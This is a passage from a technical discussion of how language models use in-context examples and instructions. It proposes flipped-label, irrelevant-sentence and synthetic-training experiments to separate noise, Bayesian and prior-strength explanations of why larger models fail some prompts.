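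A prompt with exactly 16 of its 32 labels flipped, in random order, would test the noise explanation. The flipped and correct labels cancel, so the simple two-quantity account predicts that every model stays near its prior. Shi and colleagues' theory instead predicts that larger models still lose more accuracy. That result would not prove the theory right, because a Bayesian learner could also infer from the contradictions that the labels have nothing to do with the reviews. Adding irrelevant sentences to correctly labelled exemplars would avoid this problem, because it adds noise without giving any reason to doubt the labels. Shi and colleagues' own test with irrelevant sentences measured attention, not accuracy.

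It is harder to test whether the wrong answer is the right prediction, because nobody knows how web text would continue after most of these prompts. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could search it for requests to alter a quotation and count how often the writer complied, although they might find very few. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on artificial text in which writers comply with such requests at a known rate. If writers complied 30% of the time, models should approach a probability of 0.3 for the altered ending as their predictions improve, and keep failing the task however large they become. If writers complied 90% of the time, larger models should eventually pass. In that case, a model that still favoured the familiar ending would be making an inference error, and a temporary decline at middle sizes would show that the prior had grown faster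 than the use of the instruction.
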